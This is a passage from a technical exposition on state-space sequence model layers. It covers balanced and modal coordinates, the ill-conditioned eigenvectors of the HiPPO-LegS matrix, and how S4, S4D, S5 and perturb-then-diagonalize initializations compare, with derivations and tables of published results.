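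Balanced coordinates can be very sensitive to small changes in the system when singular values nearly coincide. Take two inputs, two outputs, A = -I and B = I. If C = [1.001, 0; 0, 1], the balanced coordinates are proportional to x₁ and x₂. If C = [1, 0.001; 0.001, 1], they are proportional to x₁ + x₂ and x₁ - x₂. Changing entries of C by 0.001 has rotated the axes by 45 degrees. This sensitivity is less of a problem with a single input and output, because two directions with nearly equal singular values but opposite signs s_i remain distinguishable. For trained layers, the slow decline in singular values that Schwerdtner and colleagues found is a reason for caution, since hundreds of values in a narrow range leave small gaps between neighbours. Chahine and colleagues observed a stable ordering of the singular values, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the directions were also stable.

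Balanced form fails the decoupling test, since z₁ and z₂ influence each other in the running example. No minimal system with one input and more than one state can be both modal and balanced, because balanced form requires a diagonal P and every off-diagonal entry of P is nonzero in modal form. However, balanced coordinates are uncorrelated under white noise, unlike the modes.

The main strength of the balanced form is that it ranks coordinates by relevance. Under white noise, the variance of each coordinate equals its Hankel singular value, and so does the output energy that one unit of that coordinate releases. Ranking coordinates by size therefore also ranks them by effect. In the example, the typical size is 0.855 for z₁ and 0.138 for z₂. An experiment by Chahine and colleagues suggests that the ranking is still informative in a nonlinear network, even though the network does not match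 the assumptions behind it. They reduced an LRU layer from 256 states to 32 while it learned to classify digits. Removing the lowest-ranked coordinates barely affected accuracy, removing random ones did more harm, and removing the highest-ranked ones caused damage that further training did not repair. The test used one layer and one simple task, and it supports the ranking more than any interpretation of a particular coordinate.

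The balancing algorithm can handle several inputs and outputs without difficulty because it never has to choose among columns of the controllability matrix. Signs can still jump, as Hazewinkel's theorem implies. In S4, each channel has its own Gramians, so one can balance it separately, while an S5 layer needs a single transformation for all its features. Balancing doesn't fit Mamba in this way, because Mamba's matrices, and therefore its Gramians, change with the input. Chahine and colleagues suggest averaging the matrices over inputs, but warn that the average system may be unstable or uncontrollable. Mamba's channels also share their input and output weights, and changing coordinates separately in each channel would break that sharing.

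## Ill-conditioned eigenvectors and the HiPPO-LegS matrix

The modal form becomes unreliable when two poles nearly coincide, but it can also fail when the poles are well separated. S4 starts training from the HiPPO-LegS matrix, whose poles are at -1, -2, -3 and so on. Although this matrix is diagonalizable because its poles are distinct, its eigenvectors are almost linearly dependent. This makes its modal form useless in ordinary floating-point arithmetic with more than about twenty states.

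### Normal matrices

A matrix A is normal if AA* = A*A, where A* is the conjugate transpose of A. Normal matrices are exactly those with a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. These eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, form the columns of a unitary matrix, the complex counterpart of a rotation or reflection. A unitary change of coordinates preserves lengths and angles, so it does not magnify errors. Real symmetric matrices are normal, and so are real skew-symmetric ones such as [0, 1; -1, 0].

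For other diagonalizable matrices, the condition number of the eigenvector matrix E measures how much an error can grow in the conversion to modal coordinates. Eigenvectors have no fixed length, so this number depends on how the columns of E are scaled. *Robustifying State-space Models for Long Sequences via Approximate Diagonalization* (Yu, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines the eigenvector condition number of a matrix as the infimum over all scalings. For two eigenvectors at an angle θ, it is 1/tan(θ/2), which is 1 for a right angle, 3.7 for 30 degrees, and about 200 for the half-degree angle in the earlier example with nearly equal poles.

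Every diagonal matrix is normal, so a system in modal form has an eigenvector condition number of 1. A large condition number therefore describes the change from the original coordinates to modal coordinates, not the kernel. It matters only if lengths in the original coordinates are meaningful.

### What the LegS coordinates mean

HiPPO is a family of matrix pairs that make the state a running summary of the input's past. With the N states numbered from 0 to N - 1, the LegS pair is

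A_nk = -√((2n + 1)(2k + 1)) for n > k, -(n + 1) for n = k, and 0 for n < k

B_n = √(2n + 1)

so that three states give

A = [-1, 0, 0; -1.73, -2, 0; -2.24, -3.87, -3], B = (1, 1.73, 2.24)

Gu and colleagues note in the S4 paper that replacing a random A with the HiPPO-LegS matrix raised an earlier state-space layer's accuracy from 60% to 98% on handwritten digits read pixel by pixel.

The original HiPPO system divided both matrices by the elapsed time t, which made the state summarize the whole input since time zero. S4 dropped this factor, and for a while nobody could say what its state then contained. Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train Your HiPPO*, found the answer:

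x_n(t) = ∫ exp(-τ) L_n(exp(-τ)) u(t - τ) dτ

Here τ is the age of an input, from zero to infinity, and L_n is the Legendre polynomial of degree n, shifted to the interval from 0 to 1 and scaled so that its square integrates to 1. In terms of s = exp(-τ), which is 1 for the present and approaches 0 for the remote past, the first three are

L₀ = 1, L₁ = √3 (2s - 1), L₂ = √5 (6s² - 6s + 1)

The first state is a fading average of the input. The second weights recent and older input with opposite signs, switching at an age of about 0.69 time units, and later states record finer detail. One time unit is 1/Δ steps of the sequence. S4 initializes Δ to values between 0.001 and 0.1, so a unit is between 10 and 1,000 steps.

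The sum x₀L₀(s) + x₁L₁(s) + ... reconstructs the history. Among all polynomials in s of degree below N, it is the closest to the true input when an error at age τ counts with weight exp(-τ). This holds because the polynomials are orthonormal for that weight, which one can check from the matrices alone. Let k(t) = exp(tA)B, whose entries are exp(-t) L_n(exp(-t)), and let

G = ∫ exp(t) k(t) k(t)ᵀ dt

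The entry of G in row n and column m is the integral of exp(-t) L_n L_m, so orthonormality means G = I. The extra factor exp(t) turns A into A + ½I in the controllability Gramian, and G therefore solves the Lyapunov equation

(A + ½I)G + G(A + ½I)ᵀ + BBᵀ = 0

With G = I, this becomes A + Aᵀ + I + BBᵀ = 0. Off the diagonal, the entries of A + Aᵀ are -√((2n + 1)(2k + 1)) and those of BBᵀ are √((2n + 1)(2k + 1)), so they cancel. On the diagonal, the sum is -2(n + 1) + 1 + (2n + 1) = 0. Since A + ½I is stable, the equation has only one solution, so G is the identity.

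Because the LegS basis is orthonormal, the squared length of the state equals the weighted energy of the reconstructed history, so a 1% error in the state is a 1% error in that history. The modal coordinates of the same system have no such interpretation. Gu, Johnson and colleagues prove that no weight makes a system with A = diag(-1, -2, ...) a projection onto orthogonal functions. Decaying exponentials never change sign, so the product of two of them cannot integrate to zero under a positive weight.

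### Powers and Legendre polynomials

Let z be the modal state with every entry of B equal to 1. After a unit impulse at time zero, the modes are exp(-t), exp(-2t) and so on up to exp(-Nt), which are the powers s, s², ..., sᴺ of s = exp(-t). The LegS coordinates are sL₀(s), sL₁(s) and so on. Each L_n is a weighted sum of 1, s, ..., sⁿ, so the change of basis is simply the table of Legendre coefficients. For three states,

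x = Tz, T = [1, 0, 0; -1.73, 3.46, 0; 2.24, -13.42, 13.42]

The columns of T are the eigenvectors of the LegS matrix. Their entries grow quickly because the powers of s have to cancel. For example, L₉ never exceeds 4.4 in magnitude between 0 and 1, although its coefficients reach 1.8 million.

The condition number of T follows from orthonormality. The integral of sⁱsᵏ from 0 to 1 is 1/(i + k + 1), and a matrix with these entries, starting from i = k = 0, is a Hilbert matrix H, a standard example of ill-conditioning. For two states it is [1, 1/2; 1/2, 1/3]. That the rows of T are coefficients of orthonormal polynomials means

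THTᵀ = I, so H = (TᵀT)⁻¹

The condition number of T is therefore the square root of that of H. For T, it is about 4.4 for N = 2, 690 for N = 5, 4 million for N = 10 and 1.4 × 10¹¹ for N = 16. For large N, each additional state multiplies it by about (1 + √2)², or 5.8.

The modes are hard to distinguish because they are similar functions of time. Under the weight used for G, the angle between exp(-9t) and exp(-10t) is about 3 degrees. With ten such functions, some linear combinations are far closer to zero than one would expect from the angles between pairs.

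### Lemma 3.2 and double precision

S4 used N = 64 in its benchmark experiments. Lemma 3.2 of the S4 paper shows that the matrix V with binomial entries

V_ij = (i + j choose i - j)

diagonalizes the LegS matrix after a change of signs and units. The entry in row 3i and column i is (4i choose 2i), which is roughly 2⁴ⁱ, so the entries reach about 2^(4N/3). For N = 64 this estimate is 2⁸⁵, and the exact maximum is about 2⁸⁴. Double precision stores 53 significant bits, so near 2⁸⁴ neighbouring numbers are 2³¹, or about two billion, apart. If such terms have to cancel to give a state of ordinary size, nothing but rounding error remains. Gu and colleagues conclude that the product CV, which gives the output weights in modal coordinates, cannot be computed.

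The figures for T and V use different scalings. The eigenvectors in V have ones on the diagonal and are written in terms of Legendre polynomials scaled to equal 1 at the present. Multiplying row n of V by √(2n + 1) and column k by the binomial coefficient (2k choose k), with some changes of sign, gives T. At N = 64, this raises the largest entry from about 2⁸⁴ to about 2¹⁵⁷. T still has the smaller condition number, about 2¹⁵⁹, because the condition number also depends on the inverse. The entries of V⁻¹ reach about 2¹¹⁹, so the condition number of V exceeds 2²⁰⁰. The condition number of T passes 2⁵³ at 23 states.

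No scaling of the eigenvectors makes them well-conditioned, as the norms in the next table imply. S4 therefore avoids using the LegS matrix's eigenvectors by splitting the matrix into a normal part and a low-rank correction.

### Deleting a mode

With two states, the LegS system has the poles of the running example, -1 and -2. Its matrices are

A = [-1, 0; -1.73, -2], B = (1, 1.73), T = [1, 0; -1.73, 3.46]

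The eigenvectors are the columns of T, and the lines along them are 30 degrees apart. The kernel exp(-t) + exp(-2t) of the running example corresponds to C = (1.5, 0.289) in these coordinates.

Suppose the input has been 1 for a long time. The modal state is then z = (1, 0.5), as before, and the LegS state is x = (1, 0), which reconstructs a constant history of 1. Setting z₂ to zero removes the fast mode. In LegS coordinates this multiplies x by

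T · diag(1, 0) · T⁻¹ = [1, 0; -1.73, 0]

and the result is x = (1, -1.73). The state has doubled in length. The history it now encodes is 4 - 6s, which is -2 at present and rises to 4 in the remote past. Deleting one of two components has produced values that the input never had.

An orthogonal projection, such as deleting a coordinate on perpendicular axes, cannot lengthen a vector. Deleting a mode is an oblique projection, which moves the state parallel to one eigenvector until it lies in the span of the others. If that eigenvector is nearly parallel to the span, the state may have to move a long way. The projection that keeps only mode j has a norm equal to the length of column j of T times the length of row j of T⁻¹, and the projection that removes mode j has the same norm. This norm doesn't change when an eigenvector is rescaled, so it is a more reliable guide than the condition number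 of one particular T. For LegS it is a whole number, (N + j - 1)! / ((N - j)! (j - 1)!² (2j - 1)).

| States | Condition number of T | Mode with the largest projection norm | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | either | 2 |
| 5 | 690 | exp(-4t) | 160 |
| 10 | 4.0 million | exp(-7t) | 517,440 |
| 16 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | exp(-12t) | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 64 | 6 × 10⁴⁷ | exp(-46t) | 1.7 × 10⁴⁶ |

If a projection has norm p, the eigenvector matrix has a condition number of at least p + √(p² - 1), however the eigenvectors are scaled. With ten states, the condition number is therefore above one million even with the best scaling.

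These norms describe the worst case, but an ordinary input can come close to it. With ten states and a long constant input of 1, the LegS state again has length 1, and deleting the mode exp(-7t) changes it by a vector of length 267,000. The effect on the output depends on C. In the two-state example the output drops from 1.5 to 1, as one would expect from removing a fast mode with a residue of 1. But S4 draws the entries of C at random with a standard deviation of 1 at the start of training, as Gu and colleagues note in the S4D paper. If C is random in LegS coordinates, the residue of exp(-7t) has a typical size of 1.9 million, and deleting the mode changes an output of about 1 by several hundred thousand.

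As with two nearly equal poles, this large effect is a poor measure of what the mode contributes, because it comes from huge terms in the remaining modes that no longer cancel once the mode is removed. A modal ablation is easier to interpret when the projection norm is close to 1 in coordinates where a vector's length measures something relevant, such as the size of the remembered input.

### Other systems with one input

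For a system without a Legendre interpretation, the controllability Gramian P can be used to measure length. Mullhaupt and Riedel (2018), in *Exponential Condition Number of Solutions of the Discrete Lyapunov Equation*, call coordinates input normal when P is the identity, and show that the condition number of the transformation to such coordinates is the square root of the condition number of P. LegS coordinates are input normal if one replaces A with A + ½I.

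Mullhaupt and Riedel drew random stable discrete-time systems with one input. When A was diagonal, the median condition number of P was about 1.8 billion for 16 states and 9 × 10¹² for 24. The corresponding changes of coordinates had condition numbers of about 42,000 and 3 million. Ill-conditioned modes are therefore common in systems with one input, though LegS is an extreme case, with a condition number of 1.4 × 10¹¹ for 16 states.

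The cause lies in the Lyapunov equation, which for a diagonal A with poles Λ is ΛP + PΛ* = -BB*. With one input, the right-hand side has rank 1. *On the singular values of matrices with displacement structure* (2016) bounds the singular values of matrices that satisfy an equation of this kind, and these values fall rapidly when the poles are well separated from their mirror images across the imaginary axis. The singular values of positive definite Hankel matrices, which include the Hilbert matrix, always fall rapidly, and an n-by-n matrix of this type is within a relative error ε of a matrix whose rank grows only like log n times log(1/ε). When the singular values of P fall this way, most of the modes add almost nothing that the others could not reproduce.

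P can also be ill-conditioned when the poles are complex. *On the singular values of matrices with high displacement rank* (2017) shows that the singular values of P decline at least geometrically whenever the poles lie in a disc that stays clear of the imaginary axis. For the disc whose diameter runs from -16 to -1 on the real axis, they fall at least as fast as the powers of 0.36, so sixteen poles anywhere inside it give P a condition number of at least 4.5 million, whatever the entries of B.

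Spreading the poles far apart along the imaginary axis can prevent ill-conditioning. Two oscillations whose frequencies differ by much more than their decay rates go in and out of step many times before they fade, so the positive and negative parts of their product nearly cancel. Modes with real poles don't oscillate, so they lack this cancellation. If all modes have decay rate a, equal input weights and frequencies spaced g apart, the condition number of P is at most exp(4πa/g), however many modes there are. For a = 0.5 and g = π, this limit is 7.4.

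In discrete time, the same exception is the ring of evenly spaced poles from the section on companion forms. For a normal A with one input, Mullhaupt and Riedel prove that the condition number of P is at least the inverse square of the product of all pole magnitudes except the smallest. This bound is weak when the poles are near the unit circle. For sixteen evenly spaced poles of magnitude 0.9 and equal input weights, the condition number equals the bound, 0.9⁻³⁰, or about 24.

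More inputs also help, since Mullhaupt and Riedel's bounds grow roughly like exp(n/d) for n states and d inputs. *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control* (2013) reports that conditioning in networks of linked variables likewise worsens exponentially as one removes inputs. It also gives a chain whose controllability matrix is perfectly conditioned while its Gramian is nearly singular, so Kalman's rank test does not detect the problem. An S5 layer often has at least as many inputs as states, in which case these particular bounds impose no serious limit.

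### The pseudospectrum

Ill-conditioned eigenvectors also make the poles unreliable. The ε-pseudospectrum of A is the set of complex numbers that are eigenvalues of A + E for some matrix E of norm at most ε. It consists of discs of radius ε around the eigenvalues if A is normal, but can be far larger otherwise. By the Bauer-Fike theorem of 1960, every point in it lies within κε of an eigenvalue of A, where κ is the condition number of the eigenvector matrix.

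The LegS matrix with ten states has a zero in its top right corner, and its largest entry is about 18 in magnitude. Changing this zero to 0.0000013 turns the eigenvalues -7 and -8 into the complex pair -7.52 ± 0.11i, but the impulse response of the state changes by less than a millionth of its initial length.

Yu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. The forward error is the error in the computed eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The backward error is the distance from A to the matrix that has exactly those computed eigenvalues and eigenvectors. A small backward error is enough to reproduce the kernel, so Yu and colleagues diagonalize a slightly perturbed LegS matrix. Interpreting the poles as time scales or frequencies requires a small forward error, which cannot be achieved for LegS unless the triangular matrix is known exactly and the eigenvalues can be read from its diagonal.

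### TensorSSM

Knowing only that a condition number is finite helps little, as a recent stability proof shows. In *TensorSSM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compress large arrays of data with a network whose A is the LegS matrix plus a small term of rank 1 that depends on the input. They prove that A remains stable if the norm of this term is below 1/(2κ), where κ is again the condition number of the eigenvector matrix. The Bauer-Fike theorem then limits each eigenvalue's movement to less than half the distance to its neighbour. A lemma shows that κ is finite and depends only on the number of states.

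The lemma does not show that the permitted perturbation is large enough to be useful, because every invertible matrix has a finite condition number. TensorSSM uses 5, 8 or 10 states. Even with the best scaling of the eigenvectors, the theorem covers only perturbations with a norm up to about 0.0016 for 5 states and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for 10. Zhang and colleagues plot a matrix entry from a trained five-state model that ranges from -1.990 to -1.978, apparently the entry that equals -2 in LegS. If so, the added term has a norm of at least 0.01, about six times the theorem's limit.

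The model is probably stable anyway, for a reason that doesn't involve eigenvectors. Without input, the identity A + Aᵀ + I + BBᵀ = 0 gives

d/dt |x|² = xᵀ(A + Aᵀ)x = -|x|² - (Bᵀx)²

An added term of norm ε can raise the right-hand side by at most 2ε|x|². The state therefore keeps shrinking as long as ε is below 0.5, for any number of states, even if the term changes over time. For ten states, the orthonormal coordinates give a guarantee about a million times stronger than the modal ones do. They do not support the theorem's further claim that the decay times of the modes stay nearly the same. Individual modes can change easily, as the example with 0.0000013 shows.

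### The Schur form

One can keep perpendicular axes and still see the eigenvalues by asking for a triangular A instead of a diagonal one. Every square matrix can be written as

A = QUQ*

where Q is unitary and U is triangular with the eigenvalues of A on its diagonal. This is the Schur form. To construct it, one finds an eigenvector, rotates the axes so that the first lies along it, and repeats the procedure on the remaining dimensions. Since each step is a rotation or reflection, rounding errors do not grow, and standard algorithms return the exact Schur form of a matrix that differs from A only by about the rounding error. The computed eigenvalues can still be inaccurate if they are as sensitive as those of LegS.

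The LegS matrix is lower triangular in orthonormal coordinates, so it is already in Schur form (textbooks usually use upper triangular matrices, but reversing the order of the coordinates converts one to the other). Mullhaupt and Riedel study the discrete-time counterpart under the name "triangular input normal pairs".

Unlike a diagonal form, the Schur form does not fully decouple the coordinates. In LegS, x₀ evolves by itself, x₁ depends on x₀, x₂ depends on both, and so on. Dropping the last coordinates therefore leaves the others unchanged, and it is an orthogonal projection that lowers the degree of the polynomial that reconstructs the history. Setting x₀ to zero is also an orthogonal projection at that moment, but it changes how every other coordinate evolves from then on. With 64 states, applying a general triangular matrix takes 2,080 multiplications per step, compared with 64 for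 a diagonal matrix.

Uniqueness suffers as well. One can place the eigenvalues on the diagonal in any order, and each order has its own axes, whereas reordering modes only changes their labels. In the two-state LegS system, putting -2 first gives the coordinates

y₁ = 0.866x₀ + 0.5x₁, y₂ = -0.5x₀ + 0.866x₁

which are the old axes rotated by 30 degrees. The first coordinate now decays at rate 2 by itself, and it is no longer the fading average of the input. Each order also leaves the signs free.

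A more basic difficulty is that the Schur form depends on which directions are perpendicular in the starting coordinates. The matrices diag(-1, -2) and [-1, 0; -1.73, -2] are both Schur forms with the same diagonal, and with suitable B and C they give the same kernel, but no rotation or reflection turns one into the other. Choosing between them requires a measure of length for the state, such as one defined by the fading weight in LegS or by a Gramian.

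## Diagonal replacements for the HiPPO matrix

The LegS coordinates have an exact meaning, but their matrix is triangular and slow to apply, and ordinary arithmetic cannot convert it to modal form at the sizes S4 uses. State-space layers avoid these problems in three ways. S4 diagonalizes most of the matrix and keeps the rest as a correction. DSS, S4D and S5 leave the correction out. A later method alters the matrix slightly so that its eigenvectors become usable. All three give fast layers that train well, but they differ in how much of the Legendre description of the input's history the state keeps.

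### A normal matrix plus a rank-one correction

The split that S4 uses follows from the identity A + Aᵀ + I + BBᵀ = 0. Any matrix is the sum of its skew-symmetric part ½(A - Aᵀ) and its symmetric part ½(A + Aᵀ). For LegS, the identity gives the symmetric part, so

A = M - ½BBᵀ, where M = ½(A - Aᵀ) - ½I

M has -½ everywhere on its diagonal, -½√((2n + 1)(2k + 1)) below it and the same entries with a plus sign above it. Since M is a skew-symmetric matrix minus half the identity, it is normal, and a unitary matrix V diagonalizes it as M = VΛV*. Every column of BBᵀ is a multiple of B, so the correction has rank 1. With two states the split is

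[-1, 0; -1.73, -2] = [-0.5, 0.87; -0.87, -0.5] - [0.5, 0.87; 0.87, 1.5]

and the eigenvalues of M are -0.5 ± 0.87i. Gu and colleagues prove in the S4 paper that the other HiPPO matrices they consider split in the same way, with a correction of rank 1 or 2.

In the coordinates z = V*x, the matrix becomes Λ - pp*, where p = V*B/√2. This is the diagonal-plus-low-rank form. It needs only about N operations per step, and the kernel is cheap to compute as well. If R = (sI - Λ)⁻¹, and B and C are now written in the new coordinates, the Woodbury identity gives the transfer function as

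CRB - (CRp)(p*RB) / (1 + p*Rp)

Each of the four products is a sum of N simple fractions, such as C_jB_j/(s - λ_j). S4 evaluates them at points that correspond to the unit circle and recovers the kernel with a fast Fourier transform.

At the start of training, multiplying z by V returns the Legendre coefficients exactly, so the state as a whole keeps its HiPPO meaning. Because V is unitary, the squared length of z also still equals the weighted energy of the reconstructed history. But each coordinate z_j mixes all N coefficients, so it no longer represents a single coefficient. In the coordinate with frequency ω, coefficient n has a squared weight proportional to (n + ½)/((n + ½)² + ω²), so the weight is spread over many coefficients. With 64 states, no coefficient has more than about 3% of the weight in the fastest coordinate, and the fading average x₀ has about 28% in the slowest.

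The numbers in Λ are also easy to misread, because they are not the poles of the system. In the two-state example they are complex, as they would be for an oscillating system, but the poles are -1 and -2. To get time scales or frequencies from a trained S4 layer, one has to put the rank-one term back before calculating eigenvalues.

Training then changes Λ, p and B, after which V no longer maps the state back to Legendre coefficients. Freezing A and B prevents this. In the S4D paper, Gu and colleagues found that freezing them in small four-layer networks hardly affected accuracy on CIFAR images read pixel by pixel (86.2% against 86.3%). On spoken words, it lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 85.3%, perhaps because the initial step sizes did not suit such long recordings.

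### Leaving the correction out

While developing DSS, Gupta and colleagues found that a layer initialized with Λ alone performs almost as well as S4, which was unexpected because random diagonal matrices had performed badly. S4D-LegS, the version of S4D closest to S4, and S5 also start from Λ, although Smith and colleagues regard the exact LegS matrix as the ideal starting point. In the two-state example, removing the correction replaces two decaying modes with one oscillating pair, so it is not obvious why the result should resemble LegS.

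The explanation in the S4D paper uses the reconstructed history. At the present moment, s = 1, the Legendre polynomials take the values L_n(1) = √(2n + 1), which are the entries of B. The sum Bᵀx is therefore an estimate of the current input u. If this estimate were perfect, one could substitute it for half of the input:

x' = Ax + ½Bu + ½Bu = Ax + ½BBᵀx + ½Bu = Mx + ½Bu

According to Theorem 3 of the paper, the kernels of (M, ½B) approach those of (A, B) as the number of states grows. The result depends on the special structure of LegS. When Gu and colleagues added a random rank-one matrix to LegS instead, the kernels quickly became unrecognizable.

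The word "approach" needs some care here, because the estimate of u is good only when the recent past predicts the present. After a unit impulse, the two systems start from B and ½B, so their kernels differ by a factor of two at time zero for every N. For a steady oscillation of frequency ω, let a be the relative error of the estimate Bᵀx in the LegS system. Its magnitude is ω/√(ω² + N²), and the two responses are related by

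diagonal response = LegS response / (1 + a)

which is equivalent to a lemma of Yu and colleagues, apart from scaling. A constant input has a = 0, and the systems agree exactly. They also agree closely when ω is much smaller than N. At high frequencies the magnitude of a approaches 1, and wherever a comes close to -1 the denominator nearly vanishes. The frequency response of the diagonal system then has a spike, which is one of its modes resonating. The last spike lies near N²/π, a growth rate that Gu and colleagues had conjectured from numerical evidence. The table gives the size of x₀ there when the input oscillates with size 1.

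| States | Frequency of last spike | LegS response | Diagonal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 81 | 0.012 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 1,303 | 0.00077 | 0.64 |
| 256 | 20,860 | 0.000048 | 0.64 |

Adding states moves the last spike to higher frequencies but does not lower it. Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed input that is smooth enough, the difference between the two outputs shrinks like 1/N. Such an input has almost no energy at the spikes once N is large. They also prove that if the input can be chosen separately for each N, and concentrated near the last spike, the outputs can differ by an amount that does not shrink as N grows.

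To see whether the spikes matter after training, Yu and colleagues trained S4 and S4D to predict the frequency and amplitude of sine waves with amplitudes from 0 to 1. In one version, the training frequencies went up to 80 and the test frequencies up to 100. Both models did well within the training range. Above 80, the amplitude predicted by S4D fell below -4 as the true amplitude rose to 1. The diagonal system has a spike near 83, which is in this untrained range. S4 extrapolated much better, and it also did better when the training data left out frequencies between 40 and 60.

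A second experiment used CIFAR images as pixel sequences to compare S4D with the perturbed model described below. Both were accurate on the ordinary test images. When Yu and colleagues contaminated the images with 10% sinusoidal noise at frequencies near the spikes, only S4D failed to generalize. They chose this noise to make S4D fail, and note that the sensitive frequencies become sparser as N grows, so ordinary noise should do less harm. The discretization may also matter. Gu and colleagues observed that the bilinear rule, which S4 uses, smooths the diagonal system's kernel until it matches LegS for large N, but they did not explain why.

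Yu and colleagues' remark that the diagonal initialization "lacks an interpretation of the states" is right about exact Legendre coefficients but somewhat too strong in general. For slowly varying inputs, Vz is close to the LegS state, with an error bound that grows only like the square root of the coefficient's index. Unlike a LegS coordinate, each coordinate of z also measures how strongly the recent input oscillates at one particular frequency. Up to scale, it equals the integral of exp(λ_jτ) u(t - τ) over all ages τ, where every λ_j has real part -½.

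Two simpler versions of S4D make this frequency reading explicit. S4D-Lin sets λ_n = -½ + iπn, which gives damped Fourier waves with evenly spaced frequencies. (This is the spacing for which the last section found a well-conditioned Gramian.) S4D-Inv approximates the spectrum of M with

λ_n = -½ + i(N/π)(N/(2n + 1) - 1)

The exact frequencies matter for training. Multiplying the S4D-Lin frequencies by 100 or by 0.01 lowered accuracy on the CIFAR sequences by between 7 and 8 points. Replacing 2n + 1 with n + 1 in S4D-Inv lowered accuracy on speech by almost 40 points.

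### Perturbing before diagonalizing

Yu and colleagues object that S4D diagonalizes a different matrix from LegS, and they prefer to diagonalize LegS itself approximately. Their perturb-then-diagonalize method adds a small matrix E to the LegS matrix A, computes A + E = WΛW⁻¹, and starts training from Λ and W⁻¹B, with a random C. The resulting models, S4-PTD and S5-PTD, differ from S4D and S5 only in their starting values.

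Two bounds describe the trade-off. Let ε be an upper limit on the norm of E, and scale B and C to length 1 in the Legendre coordinates. Then the frequency response changes by at most (2 ln N + 4)ε, apart from terms of order ε². And among all perturbations of norm at most ε, at least one gives an eigenvector matrix with a condition number no greater than

4N^(3/2) (1 + ‖A‖/ε)

For 64 states, ‖A‖ is about 2,600. If ε = 10⁻⁵, the bound on the condition number is about 5 × 10¹¹, which double precision can still handle. For the matrix T in the last section, the figure was 6 × 10⁴⁷. The response changes by at most about 0.00012. With this scaling, the response of x₀ to a constant input is 1/64, or about 0.016, so the change is less than 1% of it. Yu and colleagues find a suitable E by using gradient descent to minimize the condition number plus a penalty on the norm of E.

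The kernel survives the perturbation because it depends on A in a region where A is insensitive. At frequency ω, the two responses differ by

C (iωI - A)⁻¹ E (iωI - A - E)⁻¹ B

By the identity at the start of this section, the symmetric part of A is at most -½ in every direction, so the first inverse has a norm of at most 2. The second has a norm of at most 2/(1 - 2ε) for ε below ½. The difference is then at most 4ε/(1 - 2ε) for any number of states. To first order, this is better than the published bound. The eigenvalues lie further left in the complex plane, where the norm of (sI - A)⁻¹ is very large and the pseudospectrum is therefore wide.

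The choice of E determines which points become eigenvalues. In the ten-state example of the last section, a tiny positive entry in the top right corner merged the poles -7 and -8. Changing that entry to -0.0000015 instead merges -6 and -7 into a pair near -6.5 ± 0.1i. With B and C scaled to length 1, each version's frequency response stays within about 0.000006 of the original's. Two researchers who chose different perturbations would start with practically the same kernel but different modes, and neither set would match the modes of LegS.

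The state as a whole does better because Wz is close to the Legendre coefficients for every input, including inputs at the S4D spikes. But W is not unitary, so the length of z no longer measures the energy of the history.

The perturbations that work best in practice are much larger than those the theory covers. Accuracy on the CIFAR sequences peaked when the norm of E was between 1% and 100% of the norm of A. With 64 states, even 10% would give E a norm of about 260, and the bounds on the response are useless at that size. The evidence for the method there comes from experiments such as the noise test, in which E had about 10% of the norm of A.

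The Long Range Arena averages of the period give the three approaches similar scores.

| Model | Starting matrix | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| S4, original version | LegS | 80.5% |
| S4, revised version | LegS | 86.1% |
| S4D-LegS | LegS without the correction | 84.9% |
| S4D-Inv | formula close to the above | 85.5% |
| S4-PTD | perturbed LegS | 86.6% |
| S5 | LegS without the correction | 87.5% |
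| S5-PTD | perturbed LegS | 87.6% |

These figures date from 2021 to 2023, and a transformer scored 53.7% in the same comparisons. S4's average rose by more than five points after changes such as running the layer in both directions, even though its starting matrix stayed the same. Gaps of one or two points between designs are therefore weak evidence about which matrix is better.

### The same poles in a real diagonal matrix

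In the S4D paper, Gu and colleagues tested whether the poles of LegS are enough to make it effective, without its eigenvectors. Their S4D-Real model puts the poles directly into a diagonal matrix, A = diag(-1, -2, ..., -N). It did clearly worse than S4D-Inv on all three datasets. Its accuracy was 79.3% on the CIFAR sequences, compared with 84.8% for S4D-Inv, and 10.2 points lower on speech. Its error in predicting blood oxygen from heart and pulse signals was 0.180, compared with 0.114.

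In theory, S4D-Real can express every kernel that LegS can. Both start with output weights of about 1, but in different coordinates. In a ten-state system, weights of that size on the Legendre coordinates correspond to a typical residue of 1.9 million for the mode exp(-7t), as the last section showed. S4D-Real starts with residues near 1, so to match such a kernel, gradient descent would have to increase them into the millions while keeping the large terms almost exactly cancelling.

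*Provable Benefits of Complex Parameterizations for Structured State Space Models* (Ran-Milo, Lumbroso and colleagues, 2024) proves theorems about this kind of difficulty for discrete-time diagonal layers. For a sum of n decaying exponentials with real poles, the maximum number of sign changes grows roughly in proportion to n. A single complex mode that keeps at least half its strength over t steps can change sign about t times. One theorem shows that a real layer needs at least about t/9 states to imitate such a mode closely, or about 110 states for 1,000 steps, provided the complex pole is not too close to the real axis.

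Their other main result concerns the size of the weights, and holds even when the real layer has plenty of states. Take the task of repeating the input after a delay of about t/2 steps. If a real layer does this accurately, its number of states times its largest residue must be at least

2^(t/2) / (32√t)

For t = 100, a delay of 49 steps, this is 3.5 trillion. The proof takes differences between neighbouring values of the kernel, then differences of those differences, and so on. These become exponentially small for decaying exponentials but grow for a delayed spike, so decaying exponentials can reproduce the spike only with huge coefficients. A complex layer with t states keeps all its weights moderate by using the ring of evenly spaced poles from the section on companion forms.

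Ran-Milo and colleagues confirmed the obstacle in training. They trained layers with 1,024 real states on targets only 32 steps long and compared their error with that of a layer that outputs nothing. In the best of five runs with each optimizer, the error was 77% of this baseline for a delay, about 54% for a random kernel and 81% for a simple oscillation.

LegS also has only real poles, so the limit on sign changes still applies. However, it does not need to learn enormous weights, because its triangular matrix already contains the required cancellations. The obstacle in the second theorem therefore comes from combining real poles with diagonal coordinates.

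Mamba became one of the most successful state-space models for text even though, by default, Gu and Dao start every channel with the real poles -1, -2, ..., -N, as in S4D-Real. The main difference is that Mamba is selective. To repeat an input 49 steps later, a layer with constant matrices needs a kernel that stays near zero for 48 steps and then jumps. Mamba can instead use a large step size Δ to write an important token into the state, a very small Δ to hold it there, and an input-dependent C to read it when needed, all without large terms that cancel.

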